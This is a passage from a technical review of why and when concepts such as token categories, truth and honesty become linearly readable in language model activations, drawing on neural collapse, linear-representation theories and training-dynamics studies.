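Token categories account for only a small part of how activations vary in real language models. Abrahao measured this in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The measurements group the activations in the next-to-last layer by the token that comes next, and then sort the tokens into ten categories with a clustering algorithm. The total variance splits exactly into three sums:

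Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − g_k(c)‖² + Σ_k N_k ‖g_k − μ‖².

Here n_c is the number of contexts that precede token c, and μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of their activations. Token c belongs to category k(c). Category k has N_k contexts and mean activation g_k, and μ is the overall mean.

| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
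| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on one line. The shares barely changed when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to 26,000, and they showed no consistent trend with model size. These models are far from full collapse, which would reduce the variance between contexts with the same next token to zero.

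A category can be easy to read even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. Ten category means span at most nine dimensions. In the largest Pythia model, which has 4,096 dimensions, those nine hold about 6% of the variance, roughly 30 times as much as nine average dimensions. However, a clustering algorithm will find high-variance directions in almost any data. Random point clouds with the same covariance but no linguistic content reproduced 57–92% of the apparent cluster separation. Two other results are better evidence that the models learn categories. Grouping tokens by part of speech gave similar results, and untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure.

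Abrahao also looked for a simplex frame among the categories. An earlier version, since withdrawn, reported an average cosine of about −0.10 between ten category means, close to the ideal −1/9. But centring alone produces such an average when the vectors have similar lengths, and random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better.

The theory does predict unequal lengths. Weight decay penalises every token's weight vector, so a long average vector adds more to the penalty in a category with many distinct tokens. For two categories of equally likely tokens, the length of each category's average weight vector is inversely proportional to its number of tokens. Released models show this ordering, though much more weakly. The correlation between a category's number of tokens and the length of its average weight vector was negative in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary and number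 of categories.

### Why the spread within a category cannot disappear

One might see the large spread within classes as collapse that more training would finish. Abrahao proves that some of it has to stay. Take a category of two tokens, a and b. Given that one of them comes next, the model's probability of a depends on the context through u·h, where u = w_a − w_b has length at most R. Call this probability q, and its average over contexts q̄. Let I be the mutual information between the context and the choice of token, which measures how much the context helps. The proof has three steps:

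- I ≤ Var(q)/(q̄(1 − q̄)), a standard bound on information.
- Var(q) ≤ Var(u·h)/16, because the curve that turns u·h into a probability has a slope of at most ¼.
- Var(u·h) ≤ R²D, where D is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean.

Combining them gives

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I/R².

If a and b are equally common and the context almost completely determines which one comes next, I is about log 2 ≈ 0.69 and D must be at least 2.8/R². Longer weight vectors would lower this bound, but weight decay penalizes them. If the context does not help predict which one comes next, I is zero and the activations can collapse.

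In 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the median variance of u·h was 21 times the lower bound, so the bound explains why complete collapse is impossible but not how much variance there is. Pairs with higher information (I) still tended to have more variance, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The bound remains a conjecture for categories with more than two tokens.

In the experiments on whole categories, the distance between the mean activations of different tokens in a category rose with I in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, whereas the total variance had no consistent relation to I. With part-of-speech categories, the information measured in one model also predicted the distances in another for all 12 ordered pairs of models, so the result does not just restate one model's geometry. When there are ten categories, choosing among tokens in the same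 category accounts for about 60% of the models' loss, so keeping those tokens apart could lower the loss considerably.

### Category structure rises, falls and partly returns

Abrahao then tracked the variance shares across public checkpoints. In the Pythia models, the share between categories starts at about 3% and jumps between training steps 32 and 64. It peaks at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and falls to around 6% by steps 4,000–32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it then grows again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the largest model it recovers only slightly, and in the one-billion-parameter model it mostly keeps declining, for unknown reasons.

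The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, from a different family, shows a similar pattern:

| Training tokens | Share between categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Abrahao set four criteria for this replication in advance, and three passed. The fourth required a measure of collapse among the categories to worsen by a factor of 1.3 after its early best value, but it worsened by a factor of 1.21. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did not use categories, but they also found, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, that geometry does not develop in one direction. In OLMo and Pythia models, activations first collapsed rapidly and then expanded into many more dimensions.

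The early rise fits the prediction that broad distinctions come first. The later fall fits the lower bound, since a model that gets better at using context needs more spread within its categories. Abrahao ran no intervention to test this explanation. The share can also fall without categories becoming less readable, because variance can grow in other directions and a probe is affected only by the variance along its own. Still, a probe's performance at one checkpoint does not reliably predict its performance at another, even if the loss has improved steadily in between.

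### Collapse and gender bias

Gender is a favourable case for these theories because it is a socially important concept with many tokens of its own. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with three versions that other researchers had trained further to reduce gender bias. They measured collapse on 425 gendered words, using one main measure for each of its four properties. One measure improved in all three versions, as the cosine between a word's weight vector and its class mean varied less from word to word. The other three each got worse in at least two versions. However, the spread within classes fell in all three versions when they measured it relative to the distances between weight vectors instead of between class means.

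Xu and colleagues then added this variation to the training loss as a penalty. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped word to its opposite. The penalty moved the three models 0.4 to 1.5 points closer to the ideal of 50%, in the best case from 56.9% to 55.4%. WinoBias tests whether a model can work out which person a pronoun refers to. The penalty reduced the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences for all three models, by up to 6.8 points.

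The penalty may be useful, but it is weak evidence that collapse reduces bias. It makes the cosines equal but not necessarily large, so every word could be equally misaligned with its class mean. Almost the same quantity was unrelated to validation loss among Wu and Papyan's 21 copies. The benchmarks also measure the models' outputs, not whether a linear probe can read gender, let alone bias, from their activations.

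### Concepts that are not token categories

Honesty and intent have no tokens of their own. In the last-layer theories, a context matters only through which tokens follow it and how often. If two equally frequent contexts differ in the speaker's honesty but have the same next-token probabilities, their activations coincide, like those of two examples with the same label, and no probe can separate them. These theories therefore predict that a concept can be readable only if it changes the next-token probabilities.

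A concept that changes the next token may still have no consistent direction. An honest speaker and a liar will name different cities after "The capital of Australia is" and different numbers after "The number of days in a week is". Their activations should differ along the direction that separates "Canberra" from "Sydney" for the first prompt and "seven" from "eight" for the second, and nothing in the theory implies that these directions are parallel. Refusals often start with the same few words whatever the request, so at the position where the answer begins, a refusal direction should transfer across prompts much better than an honesty direction. Both predictions are inferences from the theory, not experimental results.

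They also apply only to the last layer, where an activation affects only the next-token prediction. In earlier layers, activations also affect predictions at later positions. Information about a speaker's honesty can therefore reduce the loss on later tokens, even if it does not help predict the next one.

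## The view that a concept becomes linear when it helps predict later text

Text depends on things it does not state, such as the writer's mood, native language or honesty. If T is such a hidden variable, the probability of later text given earlier text is

p(later | earlier) = Σ_T p(later | T, earlier)·p(T | earlier).

A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring T from the text so far. Suppose a letter already contains one lie. If liars tend to lie repeatedly, the next claim is also more likely to be false, and a model that infers the writer's honesty will predict it better.

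This explains why a model might compute honesty, but not whether it stores the result along a direction that a linear probe can read.

### Concepts that determine the next token

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues give the best-known answer in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Their simplified picture of language has m yes-or-no concepts and a separate token for every combination of their values. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves sex open, so both "king" and "queen" can follow. As in the unconstrained features model, each context d has a free vector f(d) and each token c a free vector g(c). The model gives c a probability after d proportional to exp(f(d)·g(c)).

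Their first theorem is about contexts that leave a concept open. It assumes that the odds between the concept's two values are the same in all these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. Let Δ_c be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in this concept. Then Δ_c·f(d) is the log of those odds, which is the same number for every pair of tokens. For any two pairs c and c′,

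(Δ_c − Δ_c′)·f(d) = 0,

so the two differences are identical within the space that the open contexts span. In that space, "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman".

The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, which is rare in real text. The theorem is also less relevant to probes than it might seem, because a probe has to distinguish contexts that fix the concept at 1 from contexts that fix it at 0, while the theorem uses only contexts that leave it open. If both values are equally likely, the log-odds are zero and Δ_c has no component in the space the theorem covers.

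The second theorem deals with contexts that fix the concept, and here gradient descent does the work. Let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of two contexts that fix the concept at 1 and at 0 and leave everything else open. In each context half of the tokens are impossible. To push their probabilities towards zero, the model has to make Δ_c·f₁ very large and Δ_c·f₀ very negative for every pair c. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training as the loss

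Σ_c [exp(−Δ_c·f₁) + exp(Δ_c·f₀)].

This is a classification problem with two data points, f₁ and f₀, and Δ_c as the weights. Many directions would bring the loss to zero, but gradient descent is known to converge on the one with the largest margin. Every pair of tokens has the same two data points, so every Δ_c ends up pointing in the same direction, which is that of f₁ − f₀ if f₁ and f₀ are equally long. The token differences also line up with f₁ − f₀ when gradient descent adjusts the context vectors too, starting from orthogonal vectors of equal length. The difference between "queen" and "king" can then be used as the weights of a working probe.

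However, this part of training involves only one pair of contexts, so the proof does not cover the parallelism score α between contexts. The score depends on which contexts the training data contain. In an example with three concepts, a model that learns from too few kinds of context gives the second concept different directions depending on whether the first is present. A richer set of contexts makes the two directions parallel.

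Jiang and colleagues simulated random systems of three to seven concepts and trained small models on all possible contexts. The average cosine between a concept's directions in different contexts was 0.97 to 0.99. Linearity was robust to leaving out some contexts and remained reasonable with fewer dimensions. In LLaMA-2, the differences between representations of the same sentences in French and Spanish aligned better with those of French-Spanish word pairs than with those of unrelated pairs, though less closely than in the simulations.

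Honesty does not fit this view well because no tokens are specific to it, so no pair of tokens differs only in honesty.

### Activations as log-probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that each token reveal every concept. Let c be a complete configuration of the hidden concepts, and assume that the context x affects the next token y only through c. Their main result is that the last-layer activation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the configurations:

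f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁|x), log p(c₂|x), …] + b.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which for any c gives

log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y).

Average this over c with weights p(c|y). The first term on the right now depends only on y, and the second is a weighted sum of the numbers log p(c|x). On the left, the model's log-probability is f(x)·g(y) minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes that term:

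f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − remainder.

With one such equation per dimension, and token differences that are linearly independent, we can solve for f(x).

The remainder comes from log p(c|x, y). It is small if the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and if the tokens used in the equations have nearly the same p(c|y). The second condition is awkward because it requires the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) to be small, and the concepts enter the activation only through those differences.

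Liu and colleagues consider pairs of texts that differ only in one yes-or-no concept and that make its value almost certain. They show that, if the approximation holds, the difference between the two texts' activations has the same direction whatever else the texts are about, which means α = 1.

The activation encodes how strongly the text supports a concept, not whether the concept is present. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) points out that concepts can be recovered exactly only if the context fully determines them. The context often doesn't determine a user's intent. If a nurse and a poisoner type the same question, a probe can at most read the probability that it comes from a poisoner.

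Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had defined by word pairs. They compared each concept's difference vector with the probe weights for every concept. In LLaMA-2, Pythia and two other model families, each vector was closely aligned with the weights for its own concept and nearly perpendicular to those for the others, as the theory predicts. This is a weak test because a probe fitted on a set of pairs should align with the differences between those pairs under almost any theory, and Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

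### What the next-token distribution determines

Two models can make identical predictions with different activations. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out how different the activations can be. The last-layer activation affects predictions only through its dot products with differences between token vectors. If both the activations and the token differences span the whole space, any other model with the same predictions and number of dimensions has activations f̃ that satisfy

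f(x) = M·f̃(x)

for some invertible matrix M. A probe with weights w on the first model then has an exact counterpart with weights Mᵀw on the second, since w·f(x) = (Mᵀw)·f̃(x). A property is therefore linearly readable in all such models or in none. A more general version covers models with different numbers of dimensions, as long as the property lies in the part of the activation that affects predictions.

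For transfer, the theorem's guarantee covers only the extreme case, α = 1. An invertible matrix keeps parallel directions parallel, so it preserves α = 1, but it can change α = 0.5 to any value strictly between −1 and 1.

If the token differences do not span the space, activations can vary in the remaining directions without changing any prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about optimal next-token predictors. Even a perfect loss therefore does not determine what a probe will find in those directions. Researchers still keep finding parallel structure that the theorem does not guarantee. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour it, or that the models studied happen to satisfy the spanning condition.

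So the statistics of language determine whether a concept is linear in this sense, at least in the last layer of a perfectly trained model. The theorem does not establish whether honesty is linear.

### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) works out a complete mechanism for one alignment-relevant concept, truth. It starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

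They tested this on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled how certain each event is. Among 71,274 events with a definite label, 2.1% were "certain-false". Of all pairs of events from the same article, 0.09% were both certain-false, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between articles than it would if they were scattered at random.

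The clustering is real, but its relevance is doubtful because labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is true. For example, an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place contains a certain-false event. The test therefore shows that denied events cluster in news articles, but it does not show that false claims do.

Ravfogel and colleagues use sequences of four tokens, x y x′ y′, to measure how much a model gains by tracking truth. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are drawn at random from a large set A.

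Consider a model that knows all the facts but ignores whether y was correct. Its best strategy is to give g(x′) a probability of about ρ and to spread the rest evenly, for an average loss of

ρ log(1/ρ) + (1−ρ) log(|A|/(1−ρ)).

A model that does use y can be certain of g(x′) in true sequences and has to guess only in false ones, so its loss is (1−ρ) log|A|. The difference is the entropy of a biased coin:

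H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ).

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Gain from tracking truth, in bits per sequence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 |

The incentive is largest when lies are common and almost vanishes when they are rare. The calculation also assumes that one false statement guarantees the next. In the news data, if one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is also certain-false rises only from 2% to about 4%. With these numbers, the gain is about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.15 if the correlation were perfect. The incentive in real text could therefore be hundreds of times weaker than in the toy data, although a model can combine evidence from many earlier statements, and false statements may cluster more strongly in other kinds of text.

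### How normalisation makes truth linear

The simplest version of the model is a transformer with one layer, whose attention averages equally over the tokens so far. Each token has its own input vector e and output vector u, all of them perpendicular. Training changes only a matrix W, which the layer applies to the tokens before averaging. Ravfogel and colleagues found that W learns to do the following, with positive numbers a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂:

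W e_x = −a₁ e_x + b₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = a₂ e_s(y) − b₂ u_y

where s(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. The first line looks up the correct attribute of the subject and subtracts the subject itself. The second looks up the subject that fits the attribute and subtracts the attribute. The activation contains the sum of the two. If the statement is true, then s(y) = x and g(x) = y, so the terms largely cancel. If it is false, four different vectors remain, and the squared length of the sum is larger by 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂.

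The activation now contains the information, but a linear probe cannot extract it. Swapping the cities in two true statements, Paris for France and Rome for Italy, gives two false ones. Before normalisation, each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the country and a part that depends on the city, so the two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones. Any linear score therefore has the same total on both pairs, so it cannot be above the threshold for both true statements and below it for both false ones.

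The layer then divides each activation by its length, as transformers routinely do. Every activation also contains a fixed vector of length one that marks the token's position. After the division, the component along this vector is one divided by the activation's original length, so it is larger for true statements, whose activations were shorter. If a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are all 1 and the remaining position terms cancel, the original length at the attribute y is √2 for true statements and √3 for false ones. The component is then 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, and a probe can separate them with a threshold between the two values. The same probe weights work for every fact, whichever country and city it involves.

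The model both encodes this difference and uses it to predict the next attribute. After a true statement, it divides by a smaller number, which leaves larger logits and makes the prediction more confident. After a false statement, the prediction is flatter, which lowers the loss when the next attribute is random.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained all the parameters of small transformers, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The models memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. At that stage they gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences, where that prediction was almost always wrong. A probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when separation improved abruptly. At about the same time, the models became less confident after false statements. As in the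 simpler model, true and false sequences were separable only after normalisation.

Truth became separable later at higher ρ, though it still did so at ρ = 0.999. H₂(ρ) predicts this order, but the result doesn't show that H₂ is the cause. Between ρ = 0.99 and 0.999, the gain falls by a factor of 7 and the number of false examples by a factor of 10, so a model that only needed enough false sequences in training would show the same delay. No theory yet predicts how long the delay should be.

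At ρ = 1 the gain is zero, and the fully trainable models did not learn to separate true from false. In the simplest version, where attention is fixed, W develops the same structure even at ρ = 1, so truth becomes linear although it doesn't help prediction. The results differ because a model with trainable attention learns to ignore the first statement if it never helps, whereas fixed attention keeps the comparison between x and y in the activation. Usefulness therefore matters here mainly because it keeps trainable attention on the first statement.

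### From the small model to Llama and Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained ordinary small transformers on English sentences, and these models too memorised facts first and encoded truth later. The sentences came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as where someone works, and were paired so that both were true or both were false. Each model saw only one type of fact, so these experiments show that true and false sentences become separable, but not that a probe trained on one type of fact, such as workplaces, transfers to another, such as languages.

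Two predictions were tested in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The first is that false context should make the model less likely to give the correct answer. With two false sentences before the question, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely than with two true ones. We would expect this from a model that has learned that false statements tend to appear together, but a general tendency to continue the prompt's pattern would have the same effect.

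The second prediction is that the truth direction contributes to this doubt. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues then took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences in layer 11 and added three times that difference to every activation in the layer. The correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences. This shows that changing activations along the direction can affect the output, but not that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use.

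They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Each input contained four statements, and the probe's task was to predict whether the statements before the last one were true.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

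The scores are noisy, since the untrained model scored 0.38 when it should be near 0.5. Memorisation and truth encoding rise together for most of training instead of in two distinct phases. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing in a large model's training data. More importantly, they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where truth became gradually easier to read over many layers. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a linear truth direction, as it does in the small model, but large models probably produce theirs in some other way.

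### Predicting linearity from word counts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) have come closest to predicting linear structure from training data, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map, Ws + b, from the activation s of a subject ("France") in a middle layer to the final activation from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). They scored each map by its causality, which is how often using it to edit the subject's activation made the model give a different subject's answer.

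They then counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of two OLMo models and of GPT-J, an older open model. In the OLMo models, the counts covered eight points in training. The average count for a relation correlated with causality at r = 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Above a certain count, average causality exceeded 0.9:

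| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it did not matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Linearity can also be used to estimate frequency, to some extent. A statistical model that Merullo and colleagues fitted on OLMo estimated how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only GPT-J's accuracy and confidence. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurred about 27,000 times, but the estimate was about 5,800 from its pairing with "Prince William" and only 131 from its pairing with "Prince Harry".

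This is better evidence than most for a link between data and geometry, but it is observational. Models also recall frequent relations most accurately, and Merullo and colleagues did not change any counts to see whether linearity changed too. They measured maps from subjects to objects rather than directions that separate two classes. They also left out non-factual relations because they are hard to count. A model may associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" as "France" leads to "Paris". Honesty is even harder to count in this way.

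### From useful to linear

The exceptions in these studies show that a concept can be useful for prediction without becoming fully linear. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B could name the constellation of a star in 84% of cases, but the causality of the best linear map was only 44%, so the map captured only part of how the model did the task. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The one-layer transformer is a clearer example, since no linear probe can read truth from it just before normalisation.

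If a concept helps predict later text, a well-trained model will encode it somewhere, provided the model has the capacity and the earlier text contains enough evidence. Each explanation of why that encoding would be linear needs a further assumption. Jiang and colleagues assume that the concept separates the same kinds of tokens in every context, and Liu and colleagues assume that the text and the next token almost determine the concepts. Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation depends on a particular interaction between memorised facts and normalisation.

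The first two arguments apply to the last layer, where the log-odds between any two tokens are by construction a linear function of the activation. A concept that shifts the odds of the same tokens in the same way in every context will be linear in that layer. Later layers can decode information from earlier ones non-linearly, so the training objective doesn't rule out earlier layers representing a concept as a circle, a difference in the activation's length, or some more complicated code.

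Unlike the labels view, this view still predicts that concepts should become readable sooner when their earlier values better predict later text. Researchers should be able to identify these concepts from the statistics of a training corpus. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) raises this possibility for grammatical errors, though they may not cluster as falsehoods are supposed to. The training data for Pythia and OLMo are public, so researchers could measure the clustering there and compare it with when probes begin to work.

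## The view that input structure, depth and training time decide

The theories so far mostly describe a model at the minimum of its training loss, which real models have not reached. Jiang and colleagues analyze gradient descent, but their result holds only as training time goes to infinity. If the angles between a concept's directions change during training, a probe's results depend on when training stopped and on the network's initial state.

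Yang and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a very simple network. Their answer depends on how the concept is laid out in the inputs as well as the labels.

### Signal and interaction

Take two yes-or-no attributes, shape s (square +1, circle −1) and colour c (red +1, blue −1). Any vector that depends only on these two attributes has the form

r(s, c) = r₀ + s·r_S + c·r_C + sc·r_SC.

The difference between squares and circles is 2(r_S + r_SC) for red objects and 2(r_S − r_SC) for blue ones. So r_S is the part of the shape direction that both colours share, and r_SC is the part that changes sign with colour. Yang and colleagues call r_S the signal and r_SC the noise, although r_SC is an interaction between shape and colour, not random variation.

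If r_S and r_SC are perpendicular, the parallelism score α (the cosine between the two shape directions) depends only on their relative size:

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖r_SC‖²/‖r_S‖².

With no interaction, α is 1. If the interaction is as strong as the signal, α is 0, and if it is stronger, α is negative.

The inputs and the labels each have their own ratio, νx and νy. If shape and colour have separate labels, the labels contain no interaction, so νy = 0. With one-hot labels for the four combinations, r_S and r_SC are equally long and νy = 1.

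### The endpoint law

The network computes a hidden activation z = Wx and then an output W_r z. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the output weights:

½‖W_r Z − Y‖² + (1/2γ)‖W_r‖².

Here Z and Y contain the activations and labels of all the examples. Yang and colleagues assume that W_r is always the best choice for the current activations, and that the four components r₀, r_S, r_C and r_SC are perpendicular in the inputs, in the labels and in the initial activations. Each component then grows independently of the others. Write λ for the strength of a component in the activations (its squared length times the number of examples), and x and y for its strength in the inputs and labels. Then

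dλ/dt = 2γxy·λ/(1 + γλ)².

While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the component grows exponentially at the rate 2γxy. Once λ is large, growth slows down and λ approaches 2√(xyt/γ). The ratio of interaction to signal in the activations therefore tends to √(νxνy), which gives the endpoint law:

α∞ = (1 − √(νxνy))/(1 + √(νxνy)).

Suppose the interaction in the inputs is half as long as the signal, so that νx = 0.25 and the inputs have α = 0.6. Two label formats with the same information can then move α in opposite directions. With one-hot labels, √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, and training lowers α to 0.33. With a separate label for each attribute, √(0.25 × 0) = 0, and training raises α to 1.

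The labels view is a special case of this law. The unconstrained features model leaves out similarities between inputs, which is equivalent to making all inputs perpendicular to each other. Then νx = 1, and one-hot labels give α∞ = 0, which corresponds to the perpendicular edges of the tetrahedron. When inputs with a shared attribute resemble each other, one-hot labels leave some of the parallel structure, at least in a network with one hidden layer.

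### A long stay near perfect alignment

The endpoint can be a poor description of the network at any realistic training time. In the one-hot example, the signal's exponential growth rate is four times the interaction's, because νxνy = 0.25. While both are small, the interaction shrinks relative to the signal and α rises towards 1. The interaction starts to catch up only after the signal's growth has slowed.

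Random initial weights roughly preserve the ratio ν of the inputs, so α starts at about 0.6. Let the signal start at a millionth of 1/γ, and take as the unit of time how long it needs to grow to 1/γ. Solving the equations gives:

| Time | α |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| endpoint | 0.33 |

Someone who measured α at time 2 would conclude that shape has the same direction for every colour, with no sign that this was temporary. If the signal starts at 1/γ instead of a millionth of that, α never rises above 0.64. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, in networks whose α starts below its endpoint, smaller initial weights bring α closer to 1, and the time it stays there grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

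All this holds only if νxνy is below 1. If it is above 1, the interaction grows faster, and α moves towards −1 before settling at a negative value.

The weakest assumption is that the output weights are always optimal. Yang and colleagues compared their simplified training with ordinary gradient descent on all the weights. The two agreed closely later in training but differed early, when α peaked in the simplified version. They accept that the assumption does not describe the earliest part of training accurately, so the exact times in the table should be treated with caution.

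### Depth favours the labels

With L hidden layers, and under the further assumption that every layer amplifies a given component by the same factor, the ratio in the last hidden layer ends at

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1)).

With one layer this is √(νxνy) again. As L grows, the inputs matter less and the labels more. The effect on α depends on which of the two is more parallel, as the same inputs (νx = 0.25) show:

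| Hidden layers | One-hot labels (νy = 1) | Nearly separate labels (νy = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

Yang and colleagues' summary of their result, "abstraction improves with network depth", is true only when the labels are more parallel than the inputs. With one-hot labels, depth makes transfer harder. This agrees with Súkeník and colleagues' theorem that a deep network's optimum approaches that of the unconstrained features model, though the two proofs have little in common.

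In the linear theory, α moves steadily in one direction from the inputs to the last layer. The law therefore cannot explain why researchers mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers of language models.

### What nonlinearities do

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. The most familiar one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Yang and colleagues prove an attenuation law for infinitely wide layers that use ReLU, a "leaky" variant of it or the S-shaped error function:

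α after the nonlinearity = A · α before it, with 0 ≤ A ≤ 1.

A neuron with input a·s + b·c, where b > a > 0, shows why. For red objects its input is positive, and the neuron passes on the difference between squares and circles. For blue objects its input is negative, so it outputs zero for both shapes. The neuron therefore carries shape information only for red objects, and a probe fitted on red objects will rely on it.

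The ReLU can reduce α substantially. If shape and colour are equally strong, all examples of a class are identical, and α is exactly 1 before the ReLU, the formulas give α = 1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.47 after it. However, the next layer's weights can realign the directions by combining neurons. Probes on language models usually read the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, rather than the neurons directly after the nonlinearity, so the law only partly applies to them.

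Nonlinearity also changes the final value of α. The error function behaves much as the linear theory predicts when its inputs are small, but ReLU makes the outcome depend more on the inputs and less on the labels. In a linear network, separate labels guarantee α = 1 for any inputs. Yang and colleagues show that when shape and colour are equally strong, α in a ReLU network, measured before the nonlinearity, reaches 1 only if νx is at most 1. If the interaction dominates the inputs completely, α ends at −1 even with perfectly separate labels.

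### Tests on images and on words

Yang and colleagues first tested these predictions on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, in which size, orientation and the colours of the floor and walls also varied. They trained small ResNets with 20 random seeds for each setting. Larger initial weights lowered the highest α the networks reached. Networks with more blocks, up to eight, ended with a higher α, and within the eight-block networks α rose from layer to layer. In a plain convolutional network, α changed direction during training and levelled off well below 1.

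These results support the theory where it is least expected to hold, in nonlinear networks trained on messy images. But νy was at most 0.25 in all of these results, and the one-hot case, where greater depth should lower α, remained untested.

If nonlinearities make directions less parallel, as the attenuation law suggests, removing one should make them more parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this in DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained without labels. They replaced the nonlinearity in one layer at a time and measured α in that layer's output. In all 24 layers, α rose or stayed the same.

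For language, they used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and removed the nonlinearity in its last layer. The concepts were 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". They tested whether the probe could tell the two languages apart on word pairs left out of its training.

| | Original | Nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.207 | 0.242 |
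| Probe accuracy | 94.4% | 95.3% |

Alignment rose for all 18 concepts, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, and it fell slightly for French and Spanish. The test is also very different from detecting honesty or harm, because a single word's language can be identified without interpreting any context. The probes were already 94% accurate at an average α of only 0.2. Here α is the average cosine between individual word pairs, whose peculiarities make it lower than a cosine between class averages would be, but a low α clearly did not prevent a useful probe.

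### Toy languages with one-hot labels

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues run the missing one-hot test, asking how language models can learn meaningful categories from labels that are effectively one-hot.

They trained transformers on three artificial languages. In the first language, each input is an ID number, a shade and a kind of shape. For example, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are 800 examples and eight labels. The general attribute "red" never occurs as an input token, and no two examples share an ID.

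Zhao and colleagues followed the geometry by correlating the dot products between the last-layer activations of all pairs of examples with two templates. The semantic template counts how many attributes two examples share (0, 1 or 2). The label template records only whether they have the same label. Activations that match the semantic template exactly have a parallelism score of α = 1, and activations that match the label template have α = 0.

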